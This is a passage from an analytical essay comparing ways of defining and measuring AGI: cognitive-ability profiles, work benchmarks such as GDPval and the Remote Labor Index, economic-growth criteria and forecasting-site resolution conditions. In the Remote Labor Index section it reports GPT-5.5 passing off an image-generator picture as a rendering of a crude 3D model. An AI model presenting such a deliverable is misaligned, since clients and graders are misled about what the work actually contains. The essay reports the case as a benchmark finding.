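- *memory*, storing and retrieving information
- *reasoning*, drawing valid conclusions
- *metacognition*, monitoring one's own thinking
- *executive functions*, such as planning and resisting impulses

They also add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the other abilities. Unlike the list in *A Definition of AGI*, theirs has no separate heading for mathematics, and it treats knowledge of the world as a kind of memory. It also leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware and network connections, although the team still wants testers to record it. Metacognition is a useful addition because a system that knows when it is likely to be wrong can ask for help instead of confidently making a mistake.

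Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, in different formats, so that a quirk of one format doesn't distort the results. They then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. This produces a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with no overall score.

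Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median on one or more of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real situations. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many of them. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, though the researchers would still want further checks before drawing conclusions. They avoid comparing systems with the single best performer because one person's score is an unreliable basis for a standard.

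Both DeepMind frameworks use percentiles, but the same percentile can mean different things because they compare systems with different groups of people. Suppose one adult in a hundred can translate into Welsh, and a system translates as well as the median person in that group. The levels framework compares the system with skilled adults, which puts it at the 50th percentile and makes it "competent". The other framework compares it with a representative sample of adults, which puts it at about the 99.5th percentile, because it outperforms the 99 in a hundred who can't translate into Welsh and half of those who can. With a representative sample, a high percentile is therefore easier to reach for specialist skills than for things nearly everyone can do, such as following a conversation.

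The plan's main weakness is that nobody can carry it out yet. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and the team says good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, Google launched a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. Hendrycks's test has produced scores for real models, but the DeepMind team says existing efforts, including that one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

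### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory describes which abilities go together in people. A machine with a different structure and history may combine them differently. For example, GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but zero for visual reasoning, which includes reading the hands of a clock. That combination would be surprising in a person.

In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tests well. Hendrycks and colleagues say this may not hold for AI, which is one reason they give reasoning no more weight than any other ability. They also measure each ability directly instead of inferring one from another. This answers much of the objection that abilities may not be related in AI as they are in people. A test of clock reading still shows whether a system can read clocks, even if that skill is unrelated to its other abilities.

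The problem remains within each ability, however, because a few tasks have to represent many. As with the bar exam, a machine that earns the top grade in biology may lack related skills that a pupil with that grade would have. The team suggests rewording questions and trying similar ones, which would catch a system that had memorised the answers, but not necessarily one that was good at exam questions and poor at biology in other settings.

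The two teams disagree more directly about memory. Three of the ten abilities Hendrycks and colleagues score are working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval, a division taken from research on people. GPT-5 earned only 8 of the 30 points available for them. Burnell and colleagues consider the distinction between short-term and long-term memory specific to the human brain, and prefer to measure how much a system remembers, how accurately and for how long. The two approaches may differ less in practice than this suggests, because Hendrycks's storage tests also check only whether a system can recall something later, which a machine could do with a mechanism unlike anything in a brain.

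Some evidence suggests that AI abilities are correlated too. Hendrycks's team cites two earlier studies in which various abilities rose with the amount of computation used in training. If that were true of all abilities, a few tests might be enough to predict the rest. But GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 in memory storage, retrieval or speed, so relying on a few tests would be unwise for now.

Scoring AI against human abilities can also miss abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues give the example of lidar, a way of measuring distances with laser pulses that some AI systems can use as a sense. They expect to revise their list as machines develop more abilities of this kind. Such omissions matter little for judging whether AI has matched people. They matter more for predicting what a system could do, since a machine that fell short of people in one faculty might compensate with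 an ability that no person has.

### Tools that cover for missing abilities

AI systems often get around a poor memory with extra software. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One is to put everything the system might need, such as all the code for a project, into the text it reads before each reply. Another is to have it search a collection of documents for relevant passages. Both can make a system appear to have learned something that it has only reread or looked up.

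The team objects partly because rereading everything is slow and expensive, and the system may overlook important details in a very long text. The method also stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Searching documents can supply a fact, but it doesn't replace the familiarity a person builds from working with the same colleagues for a year. Hendrycks's test therefore switches off external tools for its long-term memory tasks, but allows search for questions about current affairs, where even a well-informed person has to check the news.

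Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, and point out that the brain also consists of interacting modules. Excluding those tools can change the result for the same product. Suppose a chatbot saves notes about each user and reads them at the start of every conversation. An evaluator who considers the notes part of the system would credit it with remembering, while one who considers them an external tool would not.

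Making the test longer and harder is a reasonable way to settle whether a chatbot's notes count as memory, without arguing over whether they are part of the system. People also rely on notes, and we don't usually consider doctors less capable for consulting a patient's records. If a chatbot with notes can work on a project for three months, apply what it learned in the first week and avoid repeating mistakes, its notes work as memory. If it fails because it didn't write down something it later needed, the test has revealed the weakness without banning notes. The 48-hour recall tasks are probably too easy for this, since a chatbot could pass many of them with a simple log of past conversations.

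### Which humans, and which tasks

Any comparison with "humans" depends on which people are tested and on what tasks. Many of the sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* assume knowledge of American culture, and all are in English, as the paper acknowledges. One task is to supply the next word of "White Christmas" after hearing the opening. A well-educated adult in Osaka might fail that question because they don't know the song.

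In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues formally that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the system may use. The system's generality is then its average performance over those tasks, weighted by how often each comes up. A system that completes every office task but no household task averages 95 per cent on a test with 95 office tasks and 5 household tasks, and 50 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each.

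He also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can disqualify a system as AGI. When systems are judged by average performance, this is a serious worry only near the pass mark. If the pass mark is 90 per cent and a system averages 92, replacing 3 per cent of the tasks with ones it fails could lower its average to 89. But a change of that size can't lower an average by more than three points, so a system averaging 99 would still pass.

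Majumdar also concludes that no computer program, including the AI system itself, could certify AGI correctly in every case. He draws on results from logic and computer science such as Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every other program. Testers can still collect good evidence, short of proof, that a system has reached AGI.

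Burnell and colleagues' human baseline answers part of Majumdar's main objection. Testers specify a group of people, give them the same tasks and tools as the machine, and report where the machine falls among them. "This system outperforms 70 per cent of these adults on these memory tasks" is a definite claim that others can check. The result still depends on which tasks the testers choose and the country where they recruit the adults. The framework also sets no limit on cost, so a system could outperform most of the sample by using far more computing power than anyone would pay for in practice.

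## Doing paid work as well as people do

Some criteria for AGI judge machines the way employers usually judge job applicants, by whether they can do the work rather than by how they score on separate mental faculties. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

### What OpenAI's definition leaves open

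The charter doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. The comparison is presumably with people who do the work for a living, but an excellent accountant is a much higher standard than a typical one.

"Most" is harder to define. Suppose an economy has 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each. The office workers earn $3.6 million of the $6 million total. A system that could do all the office work and nothing else would do 60 per cent of the work measured by wages, but only 40 per cent measured by number of workers. If work is measured by tasks instead, a system that could do four-fifths of the tasks in every job would do most of the work, even though it could not take over any whole job.

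The set of valuable work also changes. In 1800 most people worked on farms, and machines now do nearly all the ploughing and threshing that occupied them. By the standard of 1800, today's farm machinery would already meet much of the definition. The charter presumably refers to the work people do for pay at the time of the judgement, but that set shrinks and changes as machines take over parts of it.

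A system is not "highly autonomous" if a professional has to check all its output. But the definition, like DeepMind's framework of ten faculties, sets no limit on cost.

OpenAI's wording has varied. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published that year emphasize AGI less than its charter did.

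### Nilsson's employment test and Ng's Turing-AGI test

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, computer programmer, financial examiner, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a system that only works at a computer could not do them all. Reporting a fraction avoids arguments about "most", and "acceptably" is a lower standard than "outperform". Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn a job through teaching and training, as people do, rather than a separate program built for each job.

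*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a version that requires only one computer. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

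This is one of the few work-based tests that include learning on the job. It also has no published set of tasks for developers to prepare for, and Ng considers such preparation the main fault of existing benchmarks. But passing once would be weak evidence of generality. A system that could do 80 per cent of remote jobs would pass a randomly chosen trial 80 per cent of the time, and ten trials in a row only about 11 per cent of the time. Ng doesn't specify how many jobs the judge should try. He says it would be good if every system failed, because that would reduce the hype around AGI.

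### GDPval: comparing finished work

OpenAI's own attempt to measure this is GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP. Among the occupations in each sector where at least 60 per cent of the work is digital, they chose those with the highest total wages. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and property managers.

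Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, which took a professional an average of about seven hours each. Other experts in the same occupation compared the human's work with the model's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one. They could sometimes guess, because OpenAI's models overused dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned itself by name.

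When GDPval launched, the experts rated work by Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By the time Patwardhan and colleagues presented GDPval at a conference in 2026, the top model had reached about 74 per cent. In the abstract of the conference version, they also narrowed the claim from "economically valuable tasks" to "knowledge-work tasks", which is more accurate for a test without manual labour. OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and gave results on other tests of professional work.

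A win rate near 50 per cent suggests that the model could do half the work, but somebody has to find out which half. The researchers estimated the effect on an expert who asks a model for a first attempt, reviews it, and does the task alone if the attempt isn't good enough. The average expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's version. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and succeeded 39 per cent of the time. The expected total is therefore:

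4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but after reviewing its work and redoing it where necessary, the expert finished only about 12 per cent faster than by working alone. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5 per cent of the time, the expert would have been better off working alone. The calculation somewhat understates the models' benefit, since a real expert would often repair a poor draft instead of starting again. It still shows why the charter's requirement of autonomy matters.

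The experts may also have been swayed by attractive layout when the content was no better. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests this possibility, and points out that Claude did best on formatted files and much less well on plain text. Clients do pay for good presentation, so favoring it isn't simply a grading error. But a correct total matters more than a spreadsheet's appearance, and a grader with an hour to spend may not notice a wrong one.

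### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The same autumn, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released a benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, with far lower scores. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual projects. The benchmark has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

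An AI system receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the complete project. In one project, it gets a voice recording and has to produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. In another, it has to redesign an engagement ring with a different cut of stone and supply a 3D model and realistic pictures. Three evaluators compare the result with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that pass by majority vote.

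The figures below come from Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and from the October leaderboard of Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm.

| Results published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Summer 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
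| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |

The top two scores correspond to 51 and 50 of the 240 projects, so their order means very little. Better models account for only part of the rise in scores since 2025. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original systems could spend at most $30 per project. By the summer of 2026, the limit was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The newer systems also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

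In 2025, evaluators most often rejected work because it looked amateurish or was incomplete. One system supplied an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Some later failures were less obvious. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To save money, the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed GPT-5.5's work on 17.9 per cent of projects, nearly three times the rate for human evaluators. To catch the fake picture, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current systems do poorly.

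Human evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time in the original study. High agreement was easy to reach because nearly every project failed, and two evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work improves. Their evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each project, while GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison, so the method may need to change as more projects come close to passing.

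### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In autumn 2025, the best system matched professionals about half the time on GDPval and one time in forty on the Remote Labor Index. The scoring rules can't explain much of this gap, because both benchmarks compare the system's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success.

The type of work probably explains more. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, which a model can produce by writing text or code. Many projects in the Remote Labor Index require a system to check its work by watching a moving image, listening to a recording or turning a 3D object around. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to systems' inability to do these checks, which is consistent with GPT-5's low marks for vision in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

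The instructions differ too. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that AI systems benefit from GDPval's detailed task descriptions, whereas real freelance briefs omit a lot. OpenAI's researchers found some support for this. When they cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, removing hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Mazeika and colleagues say that their briefs contain enough information to complete the project, but a professional may need much less explanation than a model to understand what a client wants.

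Project length doesn't explain the difference in results between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index well. The Index's freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, and models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks. But within the Index, success doesn't fall as human working time rises. An AI system might be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a musician could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes coding that would take a person hours.

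A system that passed every task in both benchmarks could still fall short of the charter's definition. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves a client or a team. Neither includes physical work.

The method of scoring can matter as much as the choice of work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 industries. On its leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6 per cent of tasks but scores 73.1 per cent, presumably because the score includes partial credit. OpenAI's launch page gives Astra 59.3 per cent on a test of the same name, without a version number. A client who needs a finished product should look at the pass rate, while one who plans to finish the job personally might care more about the score.

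### Nadella's growth criterion

In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 per cent a year. Global growth is a public measure that no AI company controls, unlike the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on.

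World output grew by about 3 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, so AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025 under Nadella's criterion of 10 per cent growth. At 3 per cent the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 10 per cent it doubles in about seven. Even a capable system might take years to raise growth, because firms are slow to adopt new technology.

The criterion is also more demanding than it looks, because a system could take over every job that GDPval covers without bringing growth near 10 per cent. GDPval covers 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of American GDP. If AI did all of that work at negligible cost, and everyone in those jobs found other work in which they produced just as much, output would be about a tenth higher. If the change took five years, it would add about two percentage points a year to growth during that time and nothing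 afterwards.

Faster, longer-lasting growth would need something more, such as AI that speeds up research or robots that can do physical work. Nadella might reply that the test should be this demanding, since a machine comparable to the Industrial Revolution should have effects on that scale. But that makes growth a test of how much AI changes the economy. A war or an electricity shortage could hold growth down after generally intelligent machines existed, and a very cheap source of energy could raise it without them.

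### Objections to measuring intelligence by paid work

Pay depends on scarcity as well as difficulty. A cleaner earns less than a financial examiner because more people can clean, even though cleaning an unfamiliar bathroom may be harder for a machine than analyzing a balance sheet. A criterion that weights work by wages gives little weight to abilities that nearly everyone has, and these are often the ones that machines lack.

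Automation can also change the weights. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, of 2.26 million Upwork contracts. After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers' education, experience and ratings became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who got hired in the most exposed types of work, while the hourly rate became more useful. If this pushes down the price of writing, writing becomes a smaller share of "economically valuable work" as machines learn to do it. A criterion can avoid the problem by using wages from a fixed date, as the Remote Labor Index does when it values each project at what the professional charged. Weighting by hours worked would also reduce the bias towards scarce skills.

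A second objection is that a large collection of narrow tools could pass. One program might do tax returns, another logos and a third translations, and together they might cover most paid work. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the pocket calculator, which took over the work of people who did arithmetic for a living but, unlike them, could not learn other jobs. They think an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably also have the general skills to learn new jobs.

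That is plausible, but the argument depends largely on the condition "without overfitting". Evaluators could check this by giving the system a job that didn't exist when its developers trained it, which is roughly what Ng's secret assignments would do. A collection of narrow tools would fail that test, however many existing jobs it covered.

Jobs also involve trust and responsibility. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* says that models seemed weaker in occupations that depend on building relationships slowly or on working out what a client really wants. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says people will still supply judgement, care and responsibility as AI improves. A client may want a lawyer who can lose her licence, and an AI system has no licence to lose, however well it drafts.

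Some of this has nothing to do with intelligence. If a court accepts only a human signature, a machine can't sign because of the law, not because it lacks ability. But people also earn trust by being reliable, and reliability can be measured. When GPT-5 lost a comparison in GDPval, other experts rated about 3 per cent of its losing entries catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. GPT-5 lost about six comparisons in ten, so roughly one piece of work in fifty was catastrophic. An employee with that record would soon lose the job, but a win rate doesn't show the problem because it counts all losses equally, whether the fault is a dangerous diagnosis or a slightly dull slide.

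Finally, paid work leaves out much of what people do. Calming a crying toddler counts as economically valuable work when a childminder does it but not when a parent does it at home. A theory of intelligence should not depend on whether someone is paid for a task. One remedy is to count unpaid tasks by the hours people spend on them, or by what it would cost to hire someone to do them. This would make the criterion harder to meet, because much unpaid work is caring for people and running a home, which require a body and often the trust of a particular person.

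### Being able to do a job and getting hired for it

Employment figures are poor evidence of what machines can do, because a system can be good enough for a job and still not get it. It may cost more than a person, or the law may forbid its use. People might keep some work even if a machine were better at all of it. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on legal work. Similarly, if computing power is scarce, a firm might use its AI to design drugs and pay people to do the bookkeeping. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, describes the economic effect of rising scores on the Remote Labor Index as a contest between expanding AI capabilities and expanding human comparative advantage.

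People also lose work to machines that do it worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that Upwork's managers said AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. Writing postings fell by 32 per cent in 2025 and translation postings by 20 per cent. Entry-level postings fell by a further 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the whole market.

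Most projects in the Remote Labor Index are in the price range that Upwork's managers described, and the best systems still fail about four-fifths of them. The comparison is loose because the types of work differ, but clients can stop hiring people even when AI systems don't produce work of professional quality. A café owner who used to pay $100 for a poster may accept a worse one that costs almost nothing.

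Demand for some services can also fall while new demand appears for others. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13 per cent. Both findings can be true if AI-related projects pay more than other projects but less than they did a year earlier, as more freelancers learn to do them.

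## Forecasting questions that fix AGI by a list of conditions

A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 can be judged only if people agree beforehand on what counts as AGI. Forecasting websites therefore use *resolution conditions*, a written list of what must happen before a question closes, and a rule for settling disputes. Metaculus, where anyone can submit predictions, has two long-running AGI questions of this kind.

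### "Weakly general AI"

A user listed only as Anthony opened one of them in January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, which later became "weakly general AI". The question asks for a single system that can do four things, all of them supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

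- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of *Winograd schemas*, such as the Winogrande collection
- reach the 75th percentile of students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working only from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

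A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The lorry couldn't go under the bridge because it was too low", "it" means the bridge, but if you change "low" to "tall", "it" means the lorry. Choosing the right meaning takes a little knowledge of lorries and bridges.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can explain its answer to an exam question or describe what is happening in the game. This requirement is meant to exclude four separate programs packaged together, but it excludes little else. Developers could train one language model specifically on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, and it would satisfy the requirement without becoming any more general.

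Current systems almost certainly meet the mathematics condition. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics in 2025, and later models are stronger. But the original wording also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Nobody could realistically enforce that limit for a model trained on much of the web, and the later wording omits it.

The Winograd condition is probably met too. According to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick thinks GPT-3 met it years ago. The article is a shaky source, since it confuses a 75 per cent score on the SAT with the 75th percentile. Even if GPT-3 passed on the original sentences, it wouldn't necessarily score 90 per cent on a more robust set. The condition is also a weaker test than it used to be, because the sentences have been public long enough for models to have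 trained on them.

Mollick's one remaining hurdle is an Atari game from 1984, presumably Montezuma's Revenge. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could work out the rooms, but ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player, while Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. It is also hard to say what "learn" means for a model that has read descriptions of the game. Somebody would also have to pay for the test, and few customers care about the result. A model that chose four actions per second would make 1.44 million decisions in 100 hours of game time, which would cost $14,400 at one cent per decision.

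*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation condition is the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. Loebner judges even asked chatbots Winograd questions, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. The contest ended in 2019, so someone also has to decide what an equivalent test would be.

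A public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers can resolve the question. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote. The official date is the day when someone first publicly described the successful system, which may be long before the vote. On 26 October 2026, the middle half of the predictions on Metaculus ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The dating rule may explain why this range began in the past. Forecasters apparently gave about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system was already public, though some of them may simply not have updated old predictions.

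### "First general AI system"

The other Metaculus question is harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction-market site, gives its conditions in an earlier wording. One unified system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
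- follow human-readable instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, when it has suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam-style questions from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU, with at least 75 per cent in every subject
- solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only its first answer to each

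The question says only that "at least some humans" can meet these conditions. Even that is doubtful for MMLU, because very few people know law, medicine and physics well enough to average 90 per cent.

By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved a copy, the question no longer required a minimum score in each subject. This matters for a claim about generality because a system that scored 92 per cent on 56 of MMLU's 57 subjects and 40 per cent on the last would now pass with an average of about 91 per cent, though it would have failed under the old wording. Leading models have averaged over 90 per cent since 2024, so the current condition is met.

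The programming condition is less certain, mainly because test results are lacking. A separate Metaculus question tracked the best score on the introductory problems in APPS, which rose from 7 to 54.5 per cent between the first two readings. The AGI question uses the interview-level problems, most of which today's models can very probably solve. Whether they reach 90 per cent depends partly on the benchmark, since even a perfect programmer would fail if more than a tenth of the problems had faulty answer checks.

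One successful demonstration each would be enough for the conversation and the model car, but someone has to arrange it. None of the Turing tests described earlier would count, because none combined two hours of conversation with images, audio and judges told to be difficult. The car is meant to show general robotic ability, but under this wording a team could train a robot on that particular kit for months. A system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't control a robot's hands.

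### A definition based on strong professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of that job's useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The definition does not include exams or games.

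Unlike OpenAI's charter, this definition specifies which humans the system is compared with, how much of each job it must do, and how much it may cost. If a professional would charge $500 for a report, using the system to produce it may cost up to $2,500. The definition also uses professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as people get better at their jobs with AI's help.

The standard is still very high, because falling short in a single occupation would disqualify the system. Nobody could test the system against the top tenth of every occupation either, so the institute asked when more than half of its own panel would agree that AGI exists. The date therefore depends on both the technology and how quickly experts notice and accept the evidence.

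The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. People often quote 2050 without that condition, but the overall chance by 2050 is only 40 per cent (50 per cent of 80 per cent). The experts put the 75 per cent point, under the same condition, at 2065, so a rough interpolation suggests that the overall chance reaches 50 per cent around 2057.

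### One survey, two wordings

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about two similar milestones. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is possible when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The latest survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the analysis covers 1,580 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. They gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2024 respondents gave the automation of all occupations a 50% chance by 2098.

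The table gives the latest median for each criterion, meaning the date by which the forecast gives a 50 per cent chance.

| Criterion | Who answered | Median date | Survey or page copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,800 Metaculus users | 3 September 2027 | 26 October 2026 |
| First general AI system | About 1,900 Metaculus users | 8 November 2030 | 26 October 2026 |
| Better than strong professionals | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
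| Better than strong professionals | AI experts | 2050, if before 2100 | April to May 2026 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | 2098 | December 2024 |

### Why the dates differ

The dates in the table are for different events. Metaculus asks when someone will announce a system that meets the conditions, the Forecasting Research Institute asks when a panel will agree, and AI Impacts asks when something will become possible. The AI Impacts answers are also almost two years older than the Metaculus ones.

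Between 20 June and 26 October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus moved the median date for the first general AI system from February 2033 to November 2030. By contrast, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 17 October 2027 in October 2025. That median moved to June 2028 and then back to September 2027, only six weeks earlier than where it started, despite a year of rapid progress. Perhaps forecasters think the remaining delay has more to do with running and judging the tests than with what machines can do.

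Wording accounts for most of the spread in the table. The earliest and latest dates are 71 years apart, and the dates from the two AI Impacts questions differ by 56 years. Both questions went to the same population of researchers in the same survey, so differences in who answered, or when, can't easily explain that gap.

A real difference between the two events can't explain the gap between their dates either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says the labour question asks about economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment would explain a later labour date, since firms often take decades to adopt new machines. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the previous survey, describes occupations becoming fully *automatable*, which requires only that machines could do the work. Machines that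 could do every task could also do every job, so the labour date should be no later than the HLMI date.

According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks differences in definition and wording contribute. "Every task" may bring to mind things people do at a computer, while "every occupation" brings to mind priests, nannies and athletes. The gap has narrowed from 69 years in the 2023 survey, mostly because the labour date moved 18 years earlier while the HLMI date moved only five. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that nearly all its questions matched those of earlier rounds, so new wording is unlikely to explain the large shifts between 2022 and 2023.

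The effect of who answers is harder to isolate. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups the same question at the same time, their medians differed by only three years. Self-selected groups may differ much more. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, who expected HLMI very soon. AI Impacts has the opposite problem, because it recruits from conferences where researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less.

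*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. It compares them with 33 superforecasters who considered the same definition in 2022 and gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. Metaculus users now give a 25 per cent chance by March 2028. This 20-year gap shouldn't be attributed entirely to who made the forecasts, because ChatGPT and four years of progress came between them.

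Metaculus users expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI, at the median. That would be around January 2030, which is, oddly, ten months before their median date for the first general AI system. Adding medians is only a rough guide, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. A forecaster could consistently believe both if she expected the model car condition to be met after superintelligence arrives, in which case the "general AI" date is largely a forecast about robots.

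### Precise conditions and the idea behind them

In 2020, a single system that could chat convincingly, do school mathematics and learn a difficult video game would have seemed remarkably general. These conditions were reasonable signs of a broader ability that nobody could measure directly. They became less reliable once developers built systems that could do most of the listed tasks but still couldn't handle a month-long project unsupervised.

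80,000 Hours makes this criticism of the harder question too. It thinks the definition is too strict because it includes a robotics condition, and too loose because it doesn't require any long task or original scientific insight. A system could meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Some forecasters may also not read the conditions closely and instead predict the arrival of whatever they mean by AGI, in which case the precise conditions are of little use.

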